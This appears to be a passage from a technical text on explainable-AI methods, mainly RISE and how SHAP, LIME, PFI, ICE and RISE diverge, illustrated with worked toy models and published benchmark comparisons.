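A simple rule for approving loans shows the opposite case. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and that half of applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor. For an applicant with savings but no guarantor, the savings alone guarantee approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. SHAP still assigns it −12.5 percentage points and the savings +37.5, which together make up the 25-point difference between the mean approval rate of 75% and this applicant's 100%.

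If all we knew about the applicant was that they had no guarantor, the expected approval rate would fall from 75% to 50%. SHAP's value function counts that fall, so the objection doesn't show that SHAP computes its own quantity wrongly. But the −12.5 is misleading if the applicant asks which facts were enough to secure the loan, and a rule is then the better explanation. This is a good reason not to treat a non-zero attribution as proof that a feature mattered to the decision.

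More worryingly, they show that an irrelevant feature can receive a larger attribution than a relevant one. The follow-up proves that this can happen for Boolean functions with any number of variables. It doesn't establish how often this happens in trained models, and it leaves the question of which kinds of function are affected to further research.

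## Masking an image at random with RISE

SHAP divides a prediction among features, but a photograph has no ready-made set of useful features. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and hardly any of them matters on its own. LIME groups the pixels into superpixels, but Petsiuk and colleagues object that these may not match the regions the model responds to. RISE avoids superpixels by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the model's output each time. Each pixel's score is the average output for the masked images in which that pixel was visible.

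In the photograph of sheep where ResNet50 detected a cow, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the network's training data contained few black sheep. The map can't confirm this, because it shows where the evidence is but not whether the network responded to the animal's colour, its shape or something else.

### Making the masks

With the settings in the original paper, the procedure for a 224 × 224 image is:

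1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros at random. Each cell is 1 with probability p, which was 0.5 in the paper.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Each cell is now 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut a 224 × 224 window out of the enlarged grid at a random position. This shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. Pixels stay as they are where the mask is 1, turn black where it is 0, and are dimmed in between.
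5. Run the model on the masked image and record its score for the class of interest.
6. Repeat with new masks, then average the masks, weighting each by its score.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking each pixel independently. Small, scattered pixel changes can sharply alter a network's output, as adversarial attacks do. There are also too many possible pixel masks to sample well, 2^50,176 compared with 2^49 for a 7 × 7 grid. Interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked image, and random shifts keep the cell boundaries from always falling in the same places.

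### Deriving the score

Let I be the image, M a random mask and f the model's score for the class. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. RISE defines the importance of pixel λ as the expected score when that pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

For masks of ones and zeros, this is a sum over all possible masks m, each weighted by its probability given that λ is visible. That probability is zero if m hides λ, and P(M = m)/P(M(λ) = 1) if m shows it. Multiplying by m(λ), which is 0 or 1, covers both cases:

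S(λ) = (1/P(M(λ) = 1)) · Σ f(I ⊙ m)·m(λ)·P(M = m)

P(M(λ) = 1) is also the mean of M(λ), so the right-hand side is E[f(I ⊙ M)·M(λ)]/E[M(λ)]. RISE estimates it from N sampled masks:

S(λ) ≈ (1/(N·E[M(λ)])) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i)·M_i(λ)

After interpolation, a pixel can be partly visible, so the condition "given that λ is visible" no longer applies exactly. The estimate becomes an average of the scores weighted by how visible the pixel was.

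### Scores for the example model

In the example, where a mask sets hidden regions to 0, the model's output is 1 if region 1 is visible, plus 2 if regions 2 and 3 are both visible. The expected outputs are therefore:

- With region 1 visible, 1 + 2p², since regions 2 and 3 are both visible with probability p².
- With region 2 visible, p + 2p = 3p, since region 1 adds 1 with probability p and region 3 completes the pair with probability p. Region 3 gets the same score.
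- With region 4 visible, p + 2p², which is the average output over all masks.

| Share visible, p | Region 1 | Regions 2 and 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.125 | 2.25 | 1.875 |

Region 4 never affects the output, but its score isn't zero. A RISE score should therefore be compared with the average output over all masks, which can be computed from the same model runs. A region that scores above that average raises the output when visible, and one that scores below it lowers the output. Dividing the difference by 1 − p gives the expected output with the region visible minus the expected output with it hidden. In the example, the results for the four regions are 1, 2p, 2p and 0. At p = 0.5 these equal the SHAP values found earlier, though this doesn't hold for every model.

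Software that colours the map from its lowest score to its highest hides the average. Region 4, which is unused, correctly looks blank at every p, but the reader can't tell that at p = 0.75 the highest-scoring regions score only 20% more than it does. A map of pure noise would also get a full range of colours.

### Choosing the settings

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE depends heavily on the number of masks, the probability p and the grid's resolution. The colour of the hidden parts matters too.

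The ranking of regions depends on p, the share of the image left visible. Region 1 leads below p = 0.5, and regions 2 and 3 lead above it. Regions 2 and 3 contribute only as a pair, and both are visible in 1 of 16 masks at p = 0.25 but in 9 of 16 at p = 0.75. A low p therefore favours regions that are enough by themselves, while a high p gives more credit to regions that need others. Neither ranking is wrong, but an analyst should check that the order holds at several values of p before claiming that one region matters more than another.

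**Number of masks.** Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment for each image classifier, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. In the example at p = 0.5, the score of region 4 is typically off by about 0.17 with 100 masks and 0.03 with 4,000. Dividing by the number of times the region was actually visible, instead of the expected number, reduces the error with 100 masks to about 0.14. Ranking regions with close scores takes more masks. At p = 0.75, a run with 100 masks would put region 1 ahead of region 2 about one time in eight. As with LIME, repeating the run with a different seed shows which parts of a map are stable.

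A coarse mask grid can't separate details much smaller than a cell. A finer grid has more cells to estimate from the same number of masks, and it hides smaller pieces of the image, which a network may not need. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tried grids of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 with four networks on photographs of manufactured goods. The finer grids didn't consistently improve the maps, and they made the maps worse for two of the networks. The comparison is rough because they tested the 8 × 8 grid on 200 images and the finer grids on only 50.

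**Masking colour.** Multiplying by zero gives black only if the mask is applied to the raw image. Many networks take images from which the software has already subtracted an average colour, and zero then means that colour. The masking colour can change which regions look relevant. If hidden regions in the example are set to −1 instead of 0, the scores at p = 0.5 are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Regions 2 and 3 now look as irrelevant as region 4, because hiding both leaves their product at 1. With either colour, masked photographs look unlike anything in the network's training data.

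*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks with every map. Reporting p and the masking colour would also make sense.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a photograph, so Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that use only the model. Both use the map to rank the pixels.

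The *deletion* test removes pixels a few at a time, in order of importance, and plots the class probability against the share removed. If the map is good, the probability drops quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The *insertion* test starts without the image's detail and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For the insertion test, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon.

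The example is small enough to run both tests by hand, here with a black canvas for insertion as well:

| Order of regions | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (RISE at p = 0.25) | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.625 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 (RISE at p = 0.75) | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | 1.625 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.375 |
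| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.625 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0.875 |

The last order, which starts with the unused region, scores poorly on both tests. The two RISE rankings get the same scores, even though they disagree about which region comes first. The third order scores best on deletion but worse than either RISE ranking on insertion. The tests favour different orders when features interact, because removing one region of a pair destroys the pair's contribution, but restoring it requires both regions. At p = 0.5 the first three regions tie, and the deletion score is 0.625 or 0.875 depending on sampling noise.

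Researchers have since used the tests on data other than photographs. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) applies them to networks that identify people by their voices, and points out that published implementations differ in some steps. For example, they can differ in how many pixels they change at a time. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### Results in the original paper

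Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared RISE with LIME, with a sliding window that covers one square of the image at a time, and with Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's gradients and internal activations.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
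|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in all four columns. But LIME used 1,000 samples per image, while RISE used 4,000 or 8,000 masks, so some of the gap may come from the larger number of model runs. The gap in VGG16 deletion scores is also small: 0.003, close to the standard deviation of 0.0025 in RISE's score between runs.

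Another test of RISE is the *pointing game*, which counts a hit when the highest point of the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. For VGG16, RISE scored 87.3% on the PASCAL VOC photographs, against 80.0% for the best method with access to the network's internals. On MSCOCO, a harder collection, RISE scored 50.7% against 49.6%. For ResNet50, RISE came slightly behind the best such method on both collections, with 88.9% against 90.6% on PASCAL VOC and 55.6% against 58.4% on MSCOCO.

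The pointing game measures how well a map agrees with human annotations, so it can penalise a map that correctly shows what the classifier relied on. If a classifier detects cows by the grass around them, a correct map may peak on grass outside the cow's bounding box and count as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore regard deletion and insertion as better tests.

Some maps in the RISE paper were noisy, with the important object picked out but speckles of high importance scattered across the background. The paper attributes this partly to using a limited number of masks, and says it happens especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. The example suggests that the background is vulnerable because an irrelevant region's expected score equals the average output, so noise in that average also appears in the region's estimated score.

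### Newer tests on classifiers

Later evaluations are less favourable to RISE. Jia and colleagues compared it with two methods that use a network's internals, Grad-CAM for three networks and attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer. Attention rollout traces how the transformer's layers pass information between image patches. They tested the methods on maps of defective chips on semiconductor wafers and on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured goods that the networks had to classify as good or defective. RISE used 4,000 masks, an 8 × 8 grid and p = 0.5. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

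| Network | Wafers: RISE | Wafers: internal method | MVTec AD: RISE | MVTec AD: internal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 + CBAM | 0.091 | 0.486 | 0.886 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.544 | 0.938 | 0.671 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.432 | 0.709 | 0.509 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.221 | 0.656 | 0.770 |

RISE won easily on the wafers and lost on the photographs for every network except ViT-Tiny. A zero on a wafer map means background, so blacking out a region removes the evidence. On a photograph, a black patch may itself look like a defect to the network. Most masked images would then get a high "defective" score regardless of which parts were visible, and RISE's map would be mostly noise. Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They ruled out only the coarse grid as the cause, and note that the masking colour and the number of masks remain untested.

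On the same photographs, however, RISE had slightly better insertion scores than the internal method for two of the four networks, and for three of the four its maps overlapped more with the defects that people had marked.

The deletion test's results also depend on how it removes pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels on the wafer maps instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout on ViT-Tiny went from the best of the four internal explanations to the second worst. They didn't repeat this check for RISE. Its masks hide regions the same way the zero-fill test does, which probably helps its score, so its lead on the wafers might also shrink with blurring.

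Other methods search for the important regions directly. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided each image into 64 regions and compared RISE with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that improves the score most. On images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, the insertion score was 0.62 for RISE, 0.47 for a simple gradient method and 0.84 for greedy search. The deletion scores, in the same order, were 0.25, 0.37 and 0.13. Greedy search took about 4,100 model runs per image, within the range RISE normally needs.

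This comparison somewhat favours search, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures. Still, the gap is large, and RISE is hard to recommend for finding a small set of regions that is enough for the prediction. Greedy search can miss interactions between regions. In the example, a search that uses only the output from revealed regions would reveal region 1 first and then get stuck, because neither region 2 nor region 3 helps until the other is visible.

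*Sparks of Explainability* describes another black-box method, based on Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each input. Its masks cover the possibilities more evenly than random ones, and it halves the computing time of earlier methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes Transformer Input Sampling, which adapts RISE to vision transformers by hiding some of the tokens that represent image patches instead of blacking out pixels.

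### Object detectors and vision-language models

An object detector returns a list of boxes with a class for each, so there is no single score to average. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, which takes one detection from the original image and measures how similar the detections on each masked image are to it in class and location. It then uses that similarity, instead of the class score, as the mask's weight. D-RISE worked on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, two detectors with quite different designs. Plain RISE can also be adapted to a detector, but according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, it then mainly explains the class and not the location.

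Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, review D-RISE and its successors and find that there is still little research on explaining detectors compared with classifiers. One successor, D-CLOSE, uses image segments of several sizes. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) reports that D-CLOSE took less computing time than D-RISE and gave better results.

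*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) tested D-RISE on Florence-2, a vision-language model that can locate objects but doesn't output confidence scores. A search method beat D-RISE by only 3.8% on insertion but by 50.7% on deletion, and the D-RISE maps were diffuse. A map that ranks the object's pixels early can do well on insertion even if it also spreads importance over much of the background.

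RISE needs little change for models that produce text. Petsiuk and colleagues explained an image-captioning model by using the probability of the next word, given the words before it, as the score. This gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption, and even for "white", a word the model had not used.

Gu and colleagues found much the same pattern on CLIP, which matches images with text, as on an ordinary classifier. With a ResNet-101 image encoder, RISE had an insertion score of 0.45, compared with 0.34 or less for the gradient methods and 0.67 for greedy search.

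They also studied two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, but didn't include RISE in that comparison. Their method, TRACE, starts like RISE by trying random masks. It then keeps the best fifth and draws the next batch mostly from the regions those masks revealed. After five rounds of 32 masks, it returns the best single mask instead of a score for every region. When the models had been wrong about which objects were present, showing them only the ten regions TRACE selected corrected 94% of Qwen's answers and 96% of LLaVA's. This shows the image contained enough evidence for the right answer, but it doesn't explain what led the model to the wrong one.

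## Why the five methods give different answers for one model

The table below lists the five results for the example model. PFI covers all 16 rows, and the other four explain the instance (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Method and setting | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI, squared error | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| ICE, change in prediction from −1 to +1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| LIME, slopes at width 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
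| SHAP, all rows as background | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE, half of the image visible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

PFI and ICE rank x2 and x3 above x1, LIME ranks x1 first, and SHAP and RISE each score all three equally. The scores are the exact values each method converges to with enough samples, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. All five methods show no effect for x4. RISE gives it 1.0, but that is the model's average output over the random masks, which is the score RISE gives any feature with no effect.

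### Three choices that define a method

Covert and colleagues found 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by taking it away from the model. Three choices define each of them:

1. How to remove a feature, meaning which values to put in its place.
2. Which behaviour of the model to measure as features disappear, such as the prediction for one instance or the loss over a dataset.
3. How to summarise the measurements. With d features, there are 2^d sets of features that could be present, and the reader usually wants one number per feature.

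F(x_S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, and u(S) is the behaviour measured for that set. KernelSHAP computes F(x_S) by filling in the missing features from background rows and averaging the outputs. It sets u(S) = F(x_S) and summarises u with the Shapley value. For PFI, u(S) is the negative of the average loss, −E[L(y, F(X_S))], and feature j's score is u(all features) − u(all except j).

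| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Values from other rows | Loss over the dataset | Drop in u when one feature goes missing |
| LIME for tables | Random values that differ from the instance's own | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| LIME for images | A default colour, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other rows | Prediction | Shapley value |
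| RISE | Zero | Prediction | Average of u when the feature is present |

PFI and KernelSHAP remove features in the same way, but they explain different model behaviours and summarise each feature's influence differently. RISE and LIME for images differ mainly in how they summarise influence, since both replace the removed parts of an image with a fixed colour, either grey or black. ICE isn't among the 26 methods that "Explaining by Removing" compares.

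Covert and colleagues argue that LIME doesn't fully remove a feature in tabular data, because the replacement still depends on the value it replaces. If the analyst declares the example's features categorical, LIME always replaces a missing x1 with −1, which is why x1 has a coefficient of 2. SHAP draws the missing value from all rows, half of which have x1 = +1, so x1 has an attribution of 1.

### Changing one choice at a time

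Because the choices are independent, an analyst can change one of them and keep the other two. This table starts from SHAP on the example model:

| What changes | x1 | x2 and x3, each | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SHAP, all rows as background) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removal: missing features become −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour: loss over the dataset | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Summary: remove one feature from the full set | 1 | 2 | 0 |
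| Summary: add one feature to the empty set | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three choices can change the ranking. The third and fourth rows agree only by coincidence. If the model were x1 + 3·x2·x3, changing the behaviour would give x2 a score of 4.5, and changing the summary would give it 3.

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make a grid of ways to remove features and ways to summarize the effect, and point out that every empty cell is a workable new method. In the extended version, they built and compared more than 60 new combinations. An analyst therefore can't settle a disagreement between the five methods by showing that each is reasonable, because dozens of others are too.

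PFI changes both the behaviour and the summary. With those two changes, the framework's formula gives 1, 4, 4 and 0, half the PFI scores. The formula averages the predictions over the replacement values before computing the loss. PFI computes the loss for each shuffled value and then averages, so it also penalises the spread of the shuffled predictions. With squared error and a model whose predictions are all correct, this doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. When the model makes errors, the two sets of scores can differ by more than a constant factor.

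### A feature that the model uses without benefit

The example model predicts every outcome correctly, which hides much of the difference between explaining predictions and explaining loss. Suppose instead that the outcome is y = x1 and the model is f = x1 + x4, so the model mistakenly uses x4. Both features are still independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1.

Every prediction is then wrong by x4, which is either 1 or −1, so the squared error is 1 in every row. Shuffling x4 can change the sign of an error but not its size, so the squared error stays at 1 and the PFI of x4 is 0. But x4 still moves every prediction 1 above or below its average over x4. Its SHAP value in each row is therefore x4 itself, and its mean absolute SHAP value is 1.

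| Measure | x1 | x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| PFI | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the reduction in loss | 1 | −1 |

An analyst who saw only the SHAP values would think that x4 is as useful as x1, while one who saw only the PFI scores might conclude that the model doesn't use x4. The second conclusion would be a serious mistake if x4 were an applicant's sex, because the model would be raising or lowering every applicant's score by a point based on sex.

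The last row of the table shows that x4 increases the model's error. Averaging x4 out of the predictions leaves only x1 and reduces the error from 1 to 0. PFI does not detect this because a shuffled x4 adds as much error as the original. A PFI of zero therefore means that the model predicts no better with the feature's actual values than with shuffled ones.

The two global games that Fumagalli and colleagues proposed in 2025 also measure predictions and performance separately. The feature x4 accounts for half of the predictions' variance but increases the error.

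### Where ICE fits

An ICE curve varies a feature's value but never removes the feature, so "how does it fill the gap?" has no answer for ICE. Fumagalli and colleagues include it by comparing the instance's prediction with the prediction at a chosen baseline value, b:

f(x) − f(b, x_−j)

This is the difference between two points on the ICE curve for feature j. As b moves along the grid, the difference traces out the whole curve. For x2 in the example, a baseline of −1 gives 3 − (−1) = 4, which is the change listed in the table of five results.

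Their account rests on *functional ANOVA*, where ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. This technique writes a function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair of features, and so on. The term for a set S is the expected prediction when the features in S are known, minus all the terms for smaller sets within S:

f_S(x) = F(x_S) − Σ f_T(x), for every T smaller than and contained in S

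With all rows as the reference, the example model decomposes into only two non-zero terms, x1 and 2·x2·x3. Two choices then determine an explanation: how missing features get their values, and how much of each interaction term each feature receives.

An analyst can fill in missing values from one fixed baseline row, draw them regardless of the known features (marginal replacement), or draw values that fit the known features (conditional replacement). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional replacement agree when the features are independent. If the model is also *multilinear* (a sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product), a baseline at the features' means agrees with both.

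The example model meets both conditions and its features average 0, so setting missing features to 0 gives the same SHAP values as averaging over all rows. Zero also works well as the masking value for RISE for this reason. A real image classifier is rarely multilinear in its pixels, so replacing pixels with black generally won't give the same result as averaging over other photographs.

Changing the baseline can change what counts as an interaction. When missing features are set to −1, the same model has an individual term of −4 for x2 at the instance, and the interaction term for x2 and x3 grows from 2 to 8, because the terms now describe departures from −1.

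**Interactions.** Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect for a single feature:

- The *pure* effect leaves out all interactions. It is the change when the feature is added to the empty set.
- The *partial* effect includes an equal share of each interaction that the feature takes part in. This is the Shapley value.
- The *full* effect includes all of each such interaction. It is the change when the feature is removed from the full set.

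For x2 in the example, the effects are:

| Missing features take | Interaction of x2 and x3 | Pure effect | Partial effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all rows, or 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

SHAP gave x2 a value of zero against the background row (−1, −1, −1, −1) because the individual term (−4) and half of the interaction (+4) cancel, as the second row shows.

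ICE shows full effects against a baseline, and the PDP shows pure effects with marginal replacement, so the PDP of x2 is flat while its ICE curves are steep. SHAP reports partial effects on the prediction, and PFI corresponds to a full effect on the loss, apart from the order of averaging described above. Fumagalli and colleagues say their framework doesn't fully cover LIME, because LIME also depends on a measure of distance.

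The share of interactions included in a feature's effect can change the sign of that effect in a trained model. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's positive rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect but positive partial and full effects, because its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" were both strongly positive. These interactions make sense, since "but" can signal that the criticism isn't the final verdict. In a list of influential words, the sign given to "but" would therefore depend on which effect the list reported.

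For boosted trees trained on California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions, but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. A correctly calculated global ranking could therefore put income near the bottom or near the top, depending on which effect it measured.

### How SHAP and RISE divide a three-way interaction

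In the example, at p = 0.5, each region's SHAP value equals RISE's average output with the region visible minus its average output with the region hidden. The two differ when three features interact, as in the model 12·x1·x2·x3 at the instance (1, 1, 1). With absent features set to 0, this model outputs 12 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise.

In the Shapley calculation, a feature adds 12 if it joins last and 0 otherwise. It joins last in a third of the possible orders, so each of the three features gets a value of 4, and the values add up to 12.

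For RISE with p = 0.5, regions 2 and 3 are both visible in a quarter of the masks that show region 1, so the average output over those masks is 12/4 = 3. When region 1 is hidden, the output is always 0. The gap is therefore 3 for each region, and the three gaps add up to only 9.

The gap of 3 is the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. The Shapley value averages over orders, which gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions. As Covert and colleagues note, RISE itself uses only the coalitions that contain the feature. Adding a constant of 10 to the model would raise each raw RISE score from 3 to 13 but leave the gap at 3 and the Shapley value at 4.

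The table gives the share of an interaction that each method assigns to one of the features involved, with missing features at 0:

| Summary | Two features | Three features | Score in 12·x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between RISE averages, p = 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Full effect | 1 | 1 | 12 |

For other values of p, the gap in this model is 12p², which is 0.75 with a quarter of the image visible and 6.75 with three quarters visible. Averaging 12p² over all p from 0 to 1 gives 4, the Shapley value again. SHAP can therefore be read as an average over every level of masking, while RISE uses the one level the analyst picked.

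Shapley values add up to the quantity explained. Banzhaf values instead satisfy *2-efficiency*, which means that if the analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of their two values. If regions 1 and 2 of this model are merged, the new region's Banzhaf value is 6, the sum of 3 and 3. Its Shapley value is also 6, but the separate Shapley values were 4 each, for a total of 8. Covert and colleagues think either property could be preferable, depending on the use. Values that add up to the quantity explained suit an account of one applicant's score. For images, where the division into regions is fairly arbitrary, there is more reason to want a merged region's value to equal the sum of the separate values, although the merger still raises region 3's Banzhaf value from 3 to 6.

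LIME can reproduce several of these summaries. If the surrogate has no penalty and its inputs record which features are present, Covert and colleagues show that its coefficients depend on the weights as follows:

- Equal weights for all sets of features give the Banzhaf values.
- KernelSHAP's weights give the Shapley values.
- Using only the full set and the sets with one feature missing gives the full effects.
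- Using only the empty set and the sets with one feature present gives the pure effects.

So the kernel, which looks like a technical setting, also determines how LIME credits interactions.

### Fitting the model in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, compare local methods by where they approximate the model. They show that eight methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple model g to the black box f near the instance x:

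g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random alteration of the instance, drawn from a distribution called the *neighbourhood*, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the altered input. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. In the versions that Han and colleagues analyse, LIME and KernelSHAP multiply features by random masks of zeros and ones, but assign different probabilities to the masks. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise. RISE, PFI and ICE aren't among the eight.

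When f is more complicated than g can represent, no single g fits everywhere. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the worst-case error of the best possible g over all inputs.

For the example model, a very narrow LIME kernel centred on the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the surrogate x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2. This surrogate is exact at the instance and when only one of x2 and x3 changes to −1, but it is wrong by 8 when both change. A very wide kernel gives the surrogate x1, which is wrong by 2 in every row. No linear model has a maximum error below 2, so the analyst has to choose between accuracy near the instance and a smaller maximum error.

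The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that no method is best everywhere, but once the analyst has specified a neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one fitted there. The proof relies on a neighbourhood built around an input that the explanation gets wrong, which may be an input nobody cares about.

Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from country data. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the predictions changed for 100 test instances. Each group of methods did best on the kind of alteration it uses itself. LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar methods did best when those features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added.

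Their recommendation for continuous data is less convincing. They favour methods that recover the weights of a linear model, as SmoothGrad does and these versions of LIME and KernelSHAP do not. Suppose a loan model subtracts one point for every 1,000 borrowed, and an applicant wants 5,000. SmoothGrad returns the weight of −1 per 1,000, which the applicant needs to work out the effect of borrowing slightly less. Zero-masking methods return −5, the weight multiplied by the loan. This is the correct change in score compared with no loan, so failing to recover the weight isn't a fault in itself.

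*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues, more harshly, that any single local explanation gives no tangible information about a model unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. In the example, the SHAP values 1, 1, 1 and 0 fit both x1 + 2·x2·x3 and x1 + x2 + x3, but changing x2 to −1 lowers the prediction by 4 in the first model and by 2 in the second. "No information" seems a little strong, since the values rule out functions with a different total. Still, an applicant can't use them to predict what would happen if one feature changed.

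### Legitimate differences and errors

A disagreement is legitimate if the methods make different choices and each result is correct for the choices behind it. SHAP, for instance, correctly gives x2 a value of either 1 or 0 in the example, depending on the background.

Sarpong and Commey go further and say that when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. This seems too strong when the methods differ in only one known respect. If the features are independent and the marginal replacement is the same, an additive model has equal pure, partial and full effects. If a trained model's effects differ by more than sampling noise under these conditions, the model must contain an interaction. Likewise, if the Banzhaf and Shapley values differ for the same regions and masking colour, the model must contain an interaction among at least three regions.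 But when methods differ in several choices at once, as PFI and LIME do, it is very hard to tell what a disagreement means.

The choice of output scale is easy to overlook. Covert and colleagues note that some methods explain a classifier's log-odds instead of its probability. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 50%. Adding the first raises the probability to 88%, and adding the second raises it only to 98%. The features interact on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale, so even two correct sets of SHAP values can differ in whether they show an interaction.

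Some results can't be explained by different choices, and they point to a mistake:

- SHAP values don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background rows. The analyst may have compared log-odds with probabilities, or used an average from different rows.
- KernelSHAP and permutation sampling disagree by more than their sampling errors, although they use the same model output and background rows. They estimate the same quantity, so one of them has a bug or an error estimate is too small.
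- A feature's ICE curves are flat in every row, but its PFI isn't zero. If the curves cover all the values that shuffling can put into a row, no prediction can change. The two calculations probably used different rows or different versions of the model.

A PFI of zero with sloping ICE curves, the reverse of the last case, is a valid result, as with x4 in the model x1 + x4. A non-zero SHAP value for a feature the model never uses is an error if the values were calculated exactly with marginal replacement, but it can be correct with conditional replacement, because an unused feature may carry information about one the model uses.

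## Explaining models whose features are correlated

The example model's features are independent, so changing one value in a row gives another row that the data could contain. In real tables, features are usually correlated. Larger loans tend to have longer terms, so an analyst who changes only the amount may create a loan that nobody takes out. The model still returns a prediction for that loan, but there is no outcome to check it against.

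All five methods make such queries:

- PFI puts a shuffled value into an otherwise unchanged row. As Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses sex produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.
- ICE moves one row along a grid, past the values that fit its other features.
- LIME draws each column of a table separately, so its samples ignore the correlations between columns.
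- SHAP splices the instance's known values into background rows.
- RISE blacks out parts of an image, and LIME greys them out.

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it uses the model's behavior near the instance. That is reasonable for a narrow kernel, but the LIME package's default kernel width also gives considerable weight to samples far from the instance.

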